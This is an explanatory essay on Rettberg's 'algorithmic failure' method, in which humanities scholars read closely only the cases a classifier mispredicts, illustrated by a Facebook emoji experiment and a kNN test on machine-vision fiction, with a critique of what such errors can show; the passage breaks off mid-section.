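# Jill Walker Rettberg on Algorithmic Failure as a Humanities Methodology

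## The idea and the Facebook experiment behind it

"Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology" is a short commentary that Jill Walker Rettberg published in the journal *Big Data & Society* in October 2022. It tests a method from *The Thick Machine*, a paper by Munk, Olesen and Jacomy of Aalborg University in Denmark that the same journal had published that January. Rettberg calls the method algorithmic failure. It uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A scholar with a large collection of texts or other cultural material trains a program to predict something about each item, then closely reads only the items it got wrong. The claim is that the errors tend to fall on rich cases, which have several plausible meanings, and that these are the cases most worth interpreting.

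Rettberg is a professor of digital culture and co-directs the Center for Digital Narrative in Norway, according to the University of Bergen's profile *Jill Walker Rettberg*. From 2018 to 2024 she led Machine Vision in Everyday Life, a project funded by the European Research Council on visual technologies in art, games, stories and social media. In the blog post *Video abstract for "Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology"*, she says she came across the Aalborg paper in the spring of 2022, while learning R, a programming language for statistics. Her project already had a dataset on machine vision in 500 artworks, games and stories, but she found its most common patterns "to be honest, a bit boring". It was obvious, for example, that people use the technology to scan things. The items that a program could not predict looked more promising to her.

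### What a classifier does

The program is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to assign new items to categories. A spam filter, for example, classifies emails. Each email has features, which are the information the classifier may use, such as the words in the message. An email that somebody has already sorted also has a label, which is its recorded category. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the label is either "spam" or "not spam".

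The developer divides the labelled emails into training data and test data. During training, the classifier receives both the features and the labels, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal settings to bring its outputs closer to the labels. During testing, the classifier receives only the features, and the developer compares its predictions with the labels held back. A misprediction, or failed prediction, is a prediction that differs from the recorded label.

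Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so 40 right and 10 wrong give 80%. Developers normally want this figure to be as high as possible, since every error a spam filter makes, for example, either hides a legitimate email or lets junk through. When developers study errors, they do so to eliminate them.

A scholar who interprets culture, by contrast, may have a hundred thousand comments and time to read only fifty closely, and must choose which fifty. A random sample would be mostly routine material, as would a sample of the most frequent patterns. The predictions are of little use to the scholar because the right answers are already recorded, but the cases that break with the patterns in the training data could serve as a shortlist.

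### Winks, twitches and explication

Munk and colleagues drew on the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz to argue that such cases deserve attention. In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, Geertz (1973) described the analysis of culture as an interpretive science in search of meaning, rather than an experimental science in search of laws. He called this work explication, which means constructing a reading of the situation in which a piece of behaviour occurs. Explaining the behaviour, in this vocabulary, means finding the rule it follows.

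Geertz's best-known illustration comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch and the other is sending a conspiratorial signal to a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. A third boy then parodies the wink to amuse his companions. Unsure of his talent, he may rehearse at home before a mirror. The original winker may also have been faking, to make bystanders suspect a plot that didn't exist. The thin description is the same in every case, that a boy contracted his eyelids. A thick description covers what he was doing, which depends on the context and on what the gesture could have meant to the people present.

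Geertz conceded that the winks are a little artificial and added a case from his field notes, a story about events of 1912 that an informant told him in Morocco in 1968. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen. A traditional trade pact entitled him to compensation, so he went with an allied Berber sheikh to the robbers' tribe, which agreed to pay him five hundred sheep. The French had recently occupied the area and forbidden such pacts. When Cohen came back with the flock, they took him for a spy for the rebels, jailed him and kept the sheep. Geertz identified three "frames of interpretation" in the episode, Jewish, Berber and French, and attributed the trouble to the clash between them. Munk and colleagues borrowed this idea of overlapping frames to explain what makes a Facebook comment hard to read.

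Geertz was arguing against ethnoscience, a school which held that a culture consists of what a person must know or believe to behave acceptably among its members. Describing a culture would then mean writing out its rules as "an ethnographic algorithm" that anybody could follow to pass for a native. Ethnoscientists were experimenting with computers by the 1960s. In *Thick Description*, the opening essay of the 1973 book, Geertz argued that only romantics or spies would see a point in mimicking natives. He proposed to judge an ethnography (the written account of a people's way of life) by whether it "sorts winks from twitches and real winks from mimicked ones".

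Munk and colleagues think this quarrel left interpretive anthropologists with an outdated habit of associating all computation with their opponents. Today's machine learning does not produce the explicit rules that ethnoscientists sought, so Geertz's objection to those rules need not count against it. The researchers built an experiment to find out whether machine learning can help with explication.

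### Guessing the emoji

In early 2016 Facebook began letting users react to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as "like". As with Ryle's winks, identical reactions can mean different things. A "haha" may express amusement, sarcasm or desperation.

The Aalborg team had already collected 25 million posts and 128 million comments from 71,000 public Facebook pages with an address in Denmark. They selected pages by address, not language, and more than a fifth of the pages were not in Danish. From these, they picked out every case in which the same person had commented on a post and left an emoji reaction on it. The reaction served as the label, which the classifier had to infer from that person's comment. The team kept only each person's first comment on a post and required at least 50 characters of text in both the post and the comment, which left 700,000 pairs.

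"Love" was by far the most common of the five reactions. A classifier trained on such data can score well by answering "love" most of the time, so the team randomly deleted pairs until each reaction was as frequent as "sad", the rarest. The final dataset held 175,000 pairs, 35,000 for each reaction, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The classifier was a neural network, which works on numbers, so each comment had to become a row of numbers with one column for every word in the collection. These columns are the features. To fill them the team used a weighting scheme called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". Term frequency measures how often a word occurs in the comment at hand. Inverse document frequency goes back to a 1972 paper by Karen Spärck Jones, and Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, gives the intuition behind it: a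 word that occurs in many documents does little to tell them apart and should weigh less than a rare one. If a collection has N documents and a word occurs in n of them, the basic formula is

idf = log(N / n)

and the weight of the word in a given comment is its term frequency times this value. Suppose that one word occurs in half of 175,000 comments and another in only 175 of them. N / n is 2 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The logarithm of 1,000 is about ten times the logarithm of 2, so each occurrence of the rare word counts about ten times as much. Word order plays no part. What reaches the network is a weighted list of words.

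A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts these weights. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The Aalborg network had two, with 1,000 and 100 units, and the team trained it on 80% of the pairs. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units did only 2% worse, while more training data helped a good deal. The team also tried a more elaborate way of building the features, grouping words into topics, but it gave poorer results than TF-IDF.

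For comparison, the researchers in the team's own laboratory, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users, played the same guessing game. They used a home-made arcade machine with emoji push buttons and green text on a black screen, which stood on the laboratory's conference table, and made 188 predictions over five days. The set-up was deliberately clumsy, to take away the names, profile pictures and comment threads that Facebook users normally rely on and that the network also lacked. The match was not perfect, since according to Munk's later summary the players saw the post as well as the comment, while the network had trained only on the text of comments.

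### Three versions of the imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, a test that a computer passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a human's. Munk and colleagues asked whom a machine should imitate if the subject is anthropology. They gave three answers and scored their network against each.

The "naive ethnoscientist" tries to pass for a native, here a Danish Facebook user, and is scored on accuracy. The network reached 51% and the players 52%. Both did far better than chance but were wrong about half the time. The players made only 188 guesses, so their figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and the one-point gap doesn't show that they did better than the network.

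The players and the network had similar totals but made different errors. The players recognised 82% of the "love" reactions but only 25% of the "wow" reactions, whereas the network's results were more even, with a low of 44% for "wow". The players also answered "love" far too often, and were right only 37% of the time when they did. Munk and colleagues suspect that experience misled the players, because on Danish Facebook itself "love" is between seven and fourteen times as common as any of the other four reactions. If so, some of the players' errors arose because the dataset was balanced, and had little to do with the comments.

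In the second version, the "reflexive ethnoscientist", the machine should imitate the players, including their mistakes. The network did this rather well. Both the players and the network predicted "angry" where the label was "sad" in 22% of cases. The players never confused "love" with "angry", and the network did so in only 2% of cases. But the network mistook "wow" for "haha" 16% of the time, compared with 3% for the players.

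These are rates for pairs of reactions, so they don't show whether the humans and the machine misjudged the same comments. Two people can mistake sadness for anger equally often but on different comments. The percentages therefore don't fully support Munk's summary that humans and machine "are wrong in the same situations". The sample is also small, with 188 guesses across five reactions, or fewer than forty per reaction on average.

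Both versions keep the ethnoscientists' ambition to write down the rules of a culture. Munk and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not have achieved this. Whatever the network has learned about Danish Facebook is stored as numerical weights, and nobody can read rules from them.

The "interpretative ethnographer" of the third version has a different job, one that comes early in fieldwork, when the anthropologist has to decide which of the many things going on are worth a thick description. A machine that imitates this person has to separate comments whose meaning is obvious from comments that allow several readings, and it does not need to agree with Facebook users at all. Its errors are useful for this task. In the first version an error is a lost point, and in the second it counts as a good imitation if the players make it too. Only in the third is the error treated as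 information about the comment. If a weighted list of words was enough to predict the reaction, there is probably not much left to interpret, but if it was not enough, the reaction may have depended on something that the words do not determine.

### Road salt, a sarcophagus and a pile of leaves

To show the difference, Munk and colleagues drew five correct predictions and five failures at random and translated them into English. One correct prediction involved a post about winter preparations, which said that twelve storage halls were full of road salt, enough for about a billion egg sandwiches. A commenter told the page to "cut the crap" and make people learn to drive instead. The network predicted "angry", which matched the label. An anthropologist would probably find little to interpret in this exchange.

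The first failed prediction concerns a comment on a post about Denmark's royal family. The Prince had decided not to be buried beside the Queen, and the palace's head of communications presented this as a natural result of his never having received the title and function he wanted. The commenter offered to swap problems with him. The commenter would happily go without a royal title for eight million a year, or for the 29 million that the sarcophagus cost, and the Prince could take over the fight with the commenter's ex and "the system". The comment ends with "Get a real problem, King Carrot." The network predicted "angry", but the commenter had clicked "haha".

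The prediction is reasonable, because the comment is plainly angry. Munk and colleagues suggest that the laugh could be scoffing, since people also laugh when they are angry, to underline their sarcasm or to show contempt. The label and the prediction may then both be partly right. Much as with the boy who parodies a wink, the meaning of the laugh depends on its context, which here is a quarrel.

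The other failure involved a post that asked readers whether they were the type to run through a pile of autumn leaves or around it. Somebody answered "Definitely through the pile" and called it the most fabulous sound of autumn. The network predicted "love", as most people would, but the label was again "haha". The researchers guess that this person may love running through leaves but feel childish saying so in public, and so adds the laugh to keep others from taking the confession too seriously. They also say that they do not know, and that an explication would need more context than the comment provides.

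All five failures in the sample were labelled "haha", and none of the five correct predictions were. The examples make a good case for the team's initial suspicion that laughter on Facebook is ambiguous, but they give less support to a claim about mispredictions in general. Munk and colleagues grant that a classifier designed to detect satire might have got some of the failures right.

### Who does the interpreting

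Neural networks are often criticised because nobody can say how they arrive at an output. Munk and colleagues consider this less of a problem for their purpose, and they compare the network to an anthropologist in the field. Geertz could not have formally explained how months among Balinese villagers had taught him that their cockfights were full of meaning, but he could write down an interpretation and check it with the villagers. Munk and colleagues argue that one can likewise judge a network by what it finds, without knowing how it found it. The comparison works for choosing cases but is weaker for checking interpretations, because someone who wrote an old Facebook comment is harder to consult than a villager whom the anthropologist sees every day.

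The authors make modest claims about the machine's contribution. In 2022 they judged that a computer could not yet write thick descriptions, so they settled for one that would help find comments that call for them. In the sarcophagus example, the network only predicted "angry" where the recorded reaction was "haha". That mismatch picks the comment out of the thousands in the test data. An ethnographer has to construct the reading that the laugh might be scorn, and that the grievance about an ex might have something to do with it.

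## Rettberg's test on 500 artworks, games and stories

Rettberg kept the basic procedure of the Facebook experiment but used a much simpler classifier, which she trained on fiction and art instead to predict whether an action is active or passive. This account draws on open sources rather than the article's full text: the abstract of *Algorithmic failure as a humanities methodology* (2022), Rettberg's blog post, the descriptions published with her code, and the research project's papers and final report.

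Rettberg called the most common patterns in the data boring, and the drones are an example. In *Controlling Drones in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Rettberg (2022) counted 259 actions by drones, and the most frequent were recording (6.2%), killing (4.2%) and scanning (3.9%). She comments that such verbs suggest tools that humans control. A scene from the Norwegian television series *Beforeigners* is harder to summarize with verbs like these. A man called Navn is hunting a rabbit with a stone when the picture cuts to a green-tinged view from above, with a cross-hatch over him. Bullets hit him while the drone's camera stays steady. The audience watches from the position of the weapon, and Rettberg argues that this makes viewers complicit in a killing they can do nothing about. A table of frequencies gives a scholar no reason to study this scene closely, and algorithmic failure is supposed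 to help find scenes that deserve such study.

### The works and the situations in them

The Bergen project defines machine vision as the registration, analysis and representation of visual data by machines, which covers everything from surveillance cameras to deepfakes. *Representations of machine vision technologies in artworks, games and narratives* (Rettberg, Kronman and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 77 games, 190 artworks and 233 narratives, which include novels, films, television series and fan fiction. Between 2019 and 2021, the team collected works in which at least one of 26 machine vision technologies plays an important part. They aimed for a broad range of popular and unusual examples, not a representative sample.

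The works come from 59 countries, but 78.6% are from North America and Europe, and the narratives are the most skewed towards the English-speaking world. To reduce the imbalance, the team hired ten students to look for films and fiction from elsewhere, and a Brazilian researcher who added 20 works from Latin America. A classifier trained on these works learns what is usual in mostly Western, often English-language, fiction, so an action that is ordinary in another tradition could look like an exception.

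A whole novel is too large a unit for studying what a technology does, so the team broke the works down into machine vision situations. *Machine vision situations* (Gunderson, Solberg and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a moment when machine vision affects what happens. It can be a scene in a film, part of a game or an entire artwork. The team found 874 situations in the 500 works.

For each situation, a researcher listed the agents and gave each agent one or more verbs. Agents can be technologies, characters, or "entities" such as a government or a corporation. The researchers could choose any verb that fit the sentence "This character is ___ing" or "This character is ___ed". Verbs ending in -ing count as active and those ending in -ed as passive.

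One of the coded works is "Drones Don't Kill People", a short story by Annalee Newitz. Its narrator is an intelligent surveillance drone, one of a group that watches a professor's family as a subcontractor to a corporation, which in turn works for the Turkish government. The drones pass on information that identifies the family as dissidents, and then receive an order to kill them. Gunderson and colleagues print the database entry for the killing:

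| Agent | Active verbs | Passive verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Corporation | Subcontracting, Employing, Deciding, Ordering | |
| Drones | Obeying, Deciding, Killing, Watching, Recording | |
| Professor | | Killed |
| Professor's wife | | Killed |
| Professor's son | | Killed |
| Professor's daughter | Evading, Watching, Screaming | Killed, Recorded |

The daughter has the verbs "Watching" and "Killed". The drones' first shot misses her, she sees them kill her family, and her screams stay in the drones' shared memory for the rest of the story. Her parents and brother die before they can react, and each has a single passive verb.

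The team's earlier scheme, which failed, recorded the "operators" of a technology and the people "watched" through it. It assumed that one person always uses machine vision as a tool to look at another. Solberg and Gunderson proposed the verbs instead, so that any agent in a situation could act, be acted upon, or both.

The scheme is flexible, but it divides verbs into active and passive by their grammatical form. "Obeying" counts as active because it ends in -ing, even though it describes submission. When Gunderson and colleagues reread Newitz's story for their article, they found a situation they had overlooked, where the drones have nothing to do and come across pictures of drones with painted faces. One of the verbs they assigned to the drones was "Bored", which is passive by the same rule, although nobody is doing anything to the drones.

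Researchers assigned all these verbs by hand. They tagged many works as a group until they agreed on most of the coding, then worked individually and met again when somebody had doubts about an entry. Rettberg and colleagues call most of the data interpretative. The label in this test is therefore a reader's judgement, unlike the Facebook label, which was the button the commenter had clicked.

### What the classifier had to go on

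The dataset has 778 characters who interact with machine vision, 90 of which are groups recorded as single entries. The team recorded each character's species, gender, race or ethnicity, age and sexuality, choosing from short lists. Species, for instance, can be animal, cyborg, fictional species, human, machine or unknown. "Unknown" can mean that the work doesn't state the trait, that the trait doesn't apply, or that it varies within a group. The Gamemasters in *The Hunger Games*, for example, include men and women, so their gender is "Unknown".

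According to the abstract, the classifier used only information about the characters. The project's final report, *What Machine Vision Does* by Rettberg, Gunderson and colleagues, lists age, gender, race and species as the basis of the predictions, but not sexuality.

In the Facebook experiment, the network received the words of the comment whose reaction it had to predict. Rettberg's classifier received information only about who was involved, not about the scene, the plot or the technology. Its task was a bit like guessing whether somebody in a photograph is pushing or being pushed, knowing only their age, gender, race and species. There may be patterns, since a culture's stories can give some kinds of people the active parts more often than others, but nobody would expect such a guess to be right every time.

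### How k-nearest neighbours works

Rettberg used k-nearest neighbours (kNN), a simple classifier that gives an item the most common label among the k known items most similar to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Store the training items with their labels.
2. Measure the distance from the new item to every stored item.
3. Pick the k stored items with the smallest distances.
4. Let those k items vote, and give the new item the winning label.

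The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to any number of columns. If p and q are two items, and p₁ and q₁ are their values in the first column, p₂ and q₂ their values in the second, and so on, then

d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²]

Traits such as "female" or "cyborg" must first be converted to numbers. One common way is to give every possible value its own column, with a 1 if it applies and a 0 if it does not. Two characters who differ only in gender then differ in two columns, "female" and "male", and each adds 1 to the sum under the square root. If they differ in m traits, the distance is √(2m), so kNN finds the characters with the most traits in common.

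Here is an invented example with three traits and five stored actions. The new action belongs to an adult human woman.

| Character in the stored action | Traits that differ | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human woman | 0 | 0 | Active |
| Adult human man | 1 | 1.41 | Active |
| Human girl | 1 | 1.41 | Passive |
| Adult male robot | 2 | 2 | Passive |
| Young male robot (a "child") | 3 | 2.45 | Passive |

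With k = 3, two of the three nearest actions are active, so the algorithm predicts "active". If the researchers had recorded a passive verb for the new action, this prediction would be wrong, and the action would go on the list for close reading. With k = 5, the algorithm uses all five stored actions, three of which are passive, so it predicts "passive" and the same action would not go on the list. The choice of k can therefore change which cases a scholar interprets.

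In *Scripts for Testing Algorithmic Failure*, the guide to the code repository, Rettberg lists R's Class package among the tools needed. According to R Documentation's *k-Nearest Neighbour Classification*, the package's kNN function uses Euclidean distance, breaks tied votes at random, and sets k to 1 unless the user chooses another value.

### A single act or a verb

Rettberg's published script sets the value of k, the split between training and test data, and what each row of data represents. The open sources used here describe the script but don't report these choices. What a row represents matters most, because the meaning of a misprediction depends on it. A row could be a single act by one character, such as the daughter's "Watching" in Newitz's story, or a verb, such as "Watching" wherever it occurs, with counts of the kinds of characters who do it.

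Suppose that each row is a single act. The daughter then has five rows with the same features, three active and two passive. If the classifier predicts "active" for all five, it is wrong about "Killed" and "Recorded", and if it predicts "passive", it is wrong about "Evading", "Watching" and "Screaming". Any classifier that gives the same answer for the same features will therefore make at least two errors on these five acts.

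When several stored items tie for the last place among the k neighbours, R's kNN function lets all of them vote by default. Suppose k is 5 and the training data contain forty acts by characters with the daughter's traits. All forty are at distance zero, so all forty vote, and the prediction is whatever such characters do most often. A misprediction would then mean that the act was unusual for that type of character. Such acts may well be worth a scholar's attention, but a simple table of counts would produce the same list.

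If each row is a verb, each verb appears once and has one label, so this contradiction disappears. A misprediction then means that the characters who share a passive verb resemble those who usually share active ones, or the reverse. The scholar gets a verb rather than a scene, and has to go back to the situations in which it occurs.

If the verb rows contain raw counts, the classifier would partly sort verbs by how common they are, unless the counts were converted to percentages first. For example, a verb with 20 men and 10 women has the same proportions as one with 2 men and 1 woman, but the distance between them is √(18² + 9²), or about 20. A verb with 18 men and 12 women is less than 3 away from the first, even though its proportions are different.

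There is little evidence about which unit Rettberg used. *Scripts for analysing data from "A Dataset Documenting Representations of Machine Vision Technologies..."* (Rettberg, 2022) describes general code for the same dataset that can prepare either kind of row. One part joins characters' traits to their actions. Another builds tables with a row for each verb, showing how often it occurs and whether it is active or passive. In the final report, Rettberg and colleagues write that the predictions drew on the traits of "the characters involved in each action". The plural "characters" fits verb rows slightly better, since many characters can share a verb, but it isn't conclusive.

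The data files use a separate row for every combination of values, so the same information can recur many times. According to the data paper, users should remove duplicates before counting anything. In an analysis with one row per act, a leftover duplicate could put the same act in both the training and the test data, which would make that act easier to predict.

### What Rettberg found

According to the abstract, the actions that the classifier got right were generally unemotional and unambiguous, and the characters treated machine vision as a simple tool. The actions it got wrong were "more ambivalent and emotionally loaded", and it was harder to say whether the character or the technology had more power. Rettberg concludes that the results support the theory of Munk and colleagues.

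The strength of this comparison depends on how many actions fell into each of the two groups and how Rettberg decided that an action was emotionally loaded. For example, it would matter whether she judged the actions before or after she knew which ones the classifier had missed. The openly available sources don't give the group sizes, her method of judging, or the classifier's accuracy.

An imbalance between the two labels could also have produced part of the result. Passive verbs describe what happens to a character, and being "Killed" or "Recorded" involves power almost by definition. If most of the training actions were active, the classifier's vote would lean towards "active" and the errors would fall mainly on passive verbs. The unpredictable actions would then tend to look more fraught even if the characters' traits had no predictive value. The Aalborg team avoided a similar problem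 by making all five emoji reactions equally frequent. It is unclear from the open sources whether Rettberg balanced her two labels.

### A wider field and a simpler program

Rettberg presents the test as more than a repetition of the Facebook experiment because it shows that the method can work in "a broader humanities domain". Films, games and novels are indeed very different from Facebook comments. However, scholars had already seen some value in a classifier's errors. *How we do things with words*, a 2019 paper on analysing text as social and cultural data, advises that disagreements between a program and human labels "can point towards interesting cases for closer analysis". It also recommends that researchers use such errors to reflect on their own concepts.

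Several humanities studies have used errors in this second way. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (2024) reviews some of them. Broadwell and colleagues trained a classifier on types of Danish folktale to find stories that move between the existing categories. Thompson and Mimno did something similar with images from Dada, the avant-garde art movement, and took the classifier's mistakes as evidence that the category has porous boundaries. Both studies used misclassifications to question the categories themselves.

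Rettberg's label has a smaller role. She used the prediction to sort actions, not to find out where activity ends and passivity begins, and the errors were interesting for what they contained, such as mixed feelings about a technology. This is closer to the Aalborg experiment, which used emoji to find ambiguous comments. Her claim is also more ambitious, because a scholar has to show that failure on one question, here who acts and who is acted upon, leads to cases that are rich in other ways.

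She also adds that the method does not need a complex neural network, so it is practical for a scholar with a few hundred works and basic R skills. A simple kNN program is also easier to interpret, because each prediction comes from particular stored examples. A scholar can look up those neighbours and ask why the new case differs from them. The Aalborg network provided only numerical weights, which could not be traced to a list of examples in this way.

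Rettberg published the code in a repository called *algorithmicfailure* so that others could repeat the test or adapt it to their own data. The repository contains one R script and two data files, covering characters and situations. Its guide permits any reuse with credit under a CC BY licence, but its citation file specifies a non-commercial licence. Anyone repeating the test should check which version of the data they have. The guide gives the total as 500 works, but its figures for games, artworks and narratives add up to 504, and Rettberg's drone paper has 797 situations instead of 874.

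The abstract leaves two questions to further research: which sorts of data suit the method, and which machine learning techniques are "most generative", or best at leading to new interpretations. The published code makes it fairly easy to start on the second question, because somebody could run another classifier on the same actions and see whether it fails on the same ones.

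## What a wrong prediction can and cannot show

Rettberg treats a failed prediction as a way to study culture rather than to audit an AI system. In her blog post, she suggests that attention to AI's "underlying epistemology", meaning its assumptions about what counts as knowing something about a case, could solve some of its ethical problems. She wants machine learning to support the way qualitative researchers gain knowledge. A classifier's output is either right or wrong, whereas qualitative researchers allow for several defensible readings of the same case.

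The post doesn't name the ethical problems, but Böhlen (2021) retells an incident in *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery* that illustrates what might change. When an Asian man applied for a new passport, image analysis software rejected his photo because it classified his eyes as closed. An official who expected some faces to fit the categories badly would have taken the rejection as a reason to look at the photo. That would have helped the applicant, but the software would still have worked worse for some faces than for others.

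Harm of this kind is the usual reason for studying failure. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted 283 reported cases of AI systems that did not work. One system, in Michigan, wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one person it accused had to file for bankruptcy. Raji and colleagues conclude that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. In Rettberg's test nobody depends on the prediction, so an error wastes at most some reading time.

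Böhlen's experiment is closer to Rettberg's. He photographed products in three grocery stores in Western New York, trained a neural network on the images from one store and tested it on the other two. It was right about 90% of the time but did much worse on canned goods and beverages. When he went back to the images, he saw that a store with poorer customers stocked mostly large cans of uniform size, while a store with richer customers had small ones. Böhlen took the errors as a sign of economic inequality that the category "canned goods" had concealed, whereas an engineer would have switched to a stronger classifier. The network responded only to differences in how the shelves looked. Böhlen, who knew the stores, made the link to income, and three stores are too few to establish it.

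### From a failed prediction to a rich case

Böhlen worked from a cluster of similar errors, whereas algorithmic failure treats each error as a hint that the case is rich. Munk, in *2022 ThickMachine*, highlights the Aalborg paper's justification for this step, which is that if a classifier is hard to train, "it is typically because the situation is ambiguous", and that the machine and the players both fail as soon as several frames of interpretation overlap. But even if overlapping frames always led to errors, most errors could still come from routine cases, which are far more common.

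Suppose a collection has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are rich and 900 are routine. A classifier gets 60 of the rich cases and 180 of the routine ones wrong. A scholar who reads all 240 errors will find that a quarter of them are rich, compared with about 10% of a random sample. But the scholar will also read 180 routine cases and miss 40 rich ones.

In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(rich | error) = P(rich) × P(error | rich) / P(error)

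The last fraction is how much better the list of errors is than a random sample, which in the example is 0.6 / 0.24, or 2.5 times. Since P(error | rich) can't be more than 1, the improvement can't be more than 1 / P(error). The Facebook network was wrong about 49% of the time, so its errors could contain at most about twice the share of rich comments found in the test data as a whole. The team had 35,000 pairs left for testing, so the list would have about 17,000 comments, and an ethnographer would still need some other way to choose among them.

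Accuracy therefore matters more to the method than its supporters suggest. Munk and colleagues argue that the standards for judging machine learning should change when the aim is explication. The later *Friction by Machine* (Madsen, Munk and Søltoft, 2023) describes mispredictions as "algorithmic friction" and rejects low accuracy as a reason to discard a model. But a classifier that is wrong in only 10% of cases gives a shorter list of errors, which could in principle be up to ten times as rich in interesting cases as a random sample. Whether it is depends on what causes the remaining errors.

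### Other causes of error

A classifier may make a wrong prediction because it lacks the information it needs. *Multimodal Metadata Assignment for Cultural Heritage Artifacts* (2024) tested programs that assign properties such as date, place and material to museum objects. The researchers looked at about 20 misclassified English descriptions for each property, and around half did not contain the answer. A curator who could settle the question by looking at the object would not call it ambiguous.

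Rettberg's classifier was deliberately given only the characters' traits, so it lacked most of the relevant information. A language model given the whole scene could easily tell who kills and who is killed, so it would make few errors and yield almost no cases to study. A wrong prediction by Rettberg's classifier shows that an action was unexpected given those traits. That may well interest a scholar of gender or race in science fiction, but it is a narrower finding than that the action is hard to interpret.

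A model can also be badly suited to its task. *Automatic Image Content Extraction* (2022), a paper on machine learning for the study of photographs, warns humanities scholars that poor performance may disappear with another model. *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (2026) gives an example of an error with a trivial cause. The study used measures of style to separate books by literary quality and misplaced only two, one of which was Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. The researchers blame a bias linked to first-person narration, which has nothing to do with quality. Few critics would deny that the novel repays close reading, but that is not why the program misplaced it.

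Whether a comment is unpredictable depends on the classifier as well as on the comment. Munk and colleagues concede that a classifier built to detect satire might have correctly predicted some of the cases theirs got wrong, but they reply that accuracy is not the point. That doesn't fully answer the problem. If a better classifier had predicted the "haha" under the sarcophagus post, the comment would have dropped off the list of failures, although its meaning would be the same.

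Sometimes the label is at fault. *Automatic Classification of Pedagogical Materials against CS Curriculum Guidelines* (2026) examines 33 computer science teaching documents for which a language model's topics did not match the instructor's at all. A few were almost entirely pictures, with no text to classify. In others the instructor's label did not fit the document, probably because somebody had uploaded the wrong file. In about 20 cases the instructor had labeled the document by its role in the course. For example, a lecture on linked lists was labeled as data structures because it came from a course on that subject, but its text was mostly about writing Java. These 20 labels depended on context, which an anthropologist might hope to find behind a wrong prediction, but a lecture on linked lists offers little to interpret.

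### Errors that come from the coding rules

Researchers who label data by hand usually follow a codebook, a document that defines each category. If its rules are unclear, a classifier can be "wrong" about a perfectly simple case. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a way to find out. They look for categories with many errors, read five to ten of the affected documents for each pattern of errors, and ask what the written rules imply. There are four possible verdicts:

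| What the researcher finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The rules clearly support the recorded label | Model error |
| The rules clearly support the model, or similar documents have different labels | Faulty or inconsistent reference label |
| The rules are incomplete or contradictory, but clearer wording would fix them | Codebook defect |
| Only a new decision about what the category means would settle it | Substantive issue |

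Tai and Li tried this on two published codebooks with Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model. The first codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. In a sample of 573 reports, the model assigned only 42% of those labelled "Other" to that type and 30% to assassination. The codebook counted a body found with bullet wounds as an assassination, even without any sign that the killers had singled out the victim. Tai and Li rewrote this rule and the definition of "Other", then tested the changes on 1,045 new reports. The model's F1 score for "Other", which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

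They left alone another weak category, government attacks on civilians, which the model often failed to recognise. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants had different labels, so no single prediction could have matched them all.

The second codebook covers politicians' statements about European summits. It had conflicting rules for statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do, and the model put too many of them in the "Descriptive" category. After a revision, the average F1 score on 321 new statements rose from 0.65 to 0.68. Tai and Li caution that a higher score only means the model reproduces the existing labels better, not that the new rule is correct. A second language model, Gemma, also did better with the revised violence codebook, but did not gain in the same way from the revised European one.

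The rule that classes a bored drone as passive in Rettberg's data could cause errors of this kind. If a classifier predicts "active" for that drone, the mismatch may reflect English grammar more than the story. A scholar could apply Tai and Li's four questions to the mispredictions before interpreting them. The substantive issues are probably closest to what Rettberg is looking for, because the existing rules can't settle them and somebody has to decide what the category should mean.

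### Chance and the choice of cases

Even with good labels and clear rules, some errors are accidents. A Facebook user may click "wow" under a sad post for no particular reason. Correct predictions can be accidents too. If a classifier has no useful information and guesses between two equally common labels, it will be right half the time. In a test like Rettberg's, half of the unpredictable actions could be missing from the list of wrong predictions.

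Political scientists have a similar problem when they use statistical models to choose countries for detailed study. Hertog (2021), in *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously*, argues that this practice promises more than it can deliver in finding the "right" cases. Consider a model that predicts economic growth from years of schooling. It estimates the average effect of schooling, but the effect in any one country may be larger or smaller, and nobody can observe it directly. The residual, which is the gap between a country's actual and predicted growth, therefore has two parts:

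residual = causal process error + background error

The causal process error is the part of the prediction error that arises because schooling works differently in the country being studied, for example because academic training undermines a productive tradition of crafts. The background error comes from everything unrelated to schooling, such as the weather or the quality of political leadership. Researchers can measure only the sum of the two. A country may be far from the prediction because of a drought, and a country that matches the prediction exactly may have errors of −1 and +1 percentage points that cancel out.

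Hertog is mainly concerned with scholars who generalize from a few cases to a whole population, and he accepts that badly predicted cases are useful for finding measurement errors and overlooked variables. His objection applies less to Rettberg's method, because a scholar interpreting a scene doesn't need it to be representative. If the scene is dull, the scholar can move on to the next. But the objection does apply to the general claim that mispredictions identify rich cases, and discarding dull scenes doesn't recover the rich ones that the classifier predicted correctly.

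### When several models fail together

Researchers can reduce the role of chance by checking whether different models fail on the same cases. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *LR-Robot* with research papers on option pricing, a branch of finance. Experts labelled 417 papers by type of asset, option and mathematical model. Five language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek then each classified the papers three times from their abstracts. The researchers counted a run as a complete miss if none of the model's labels matched the experts'.

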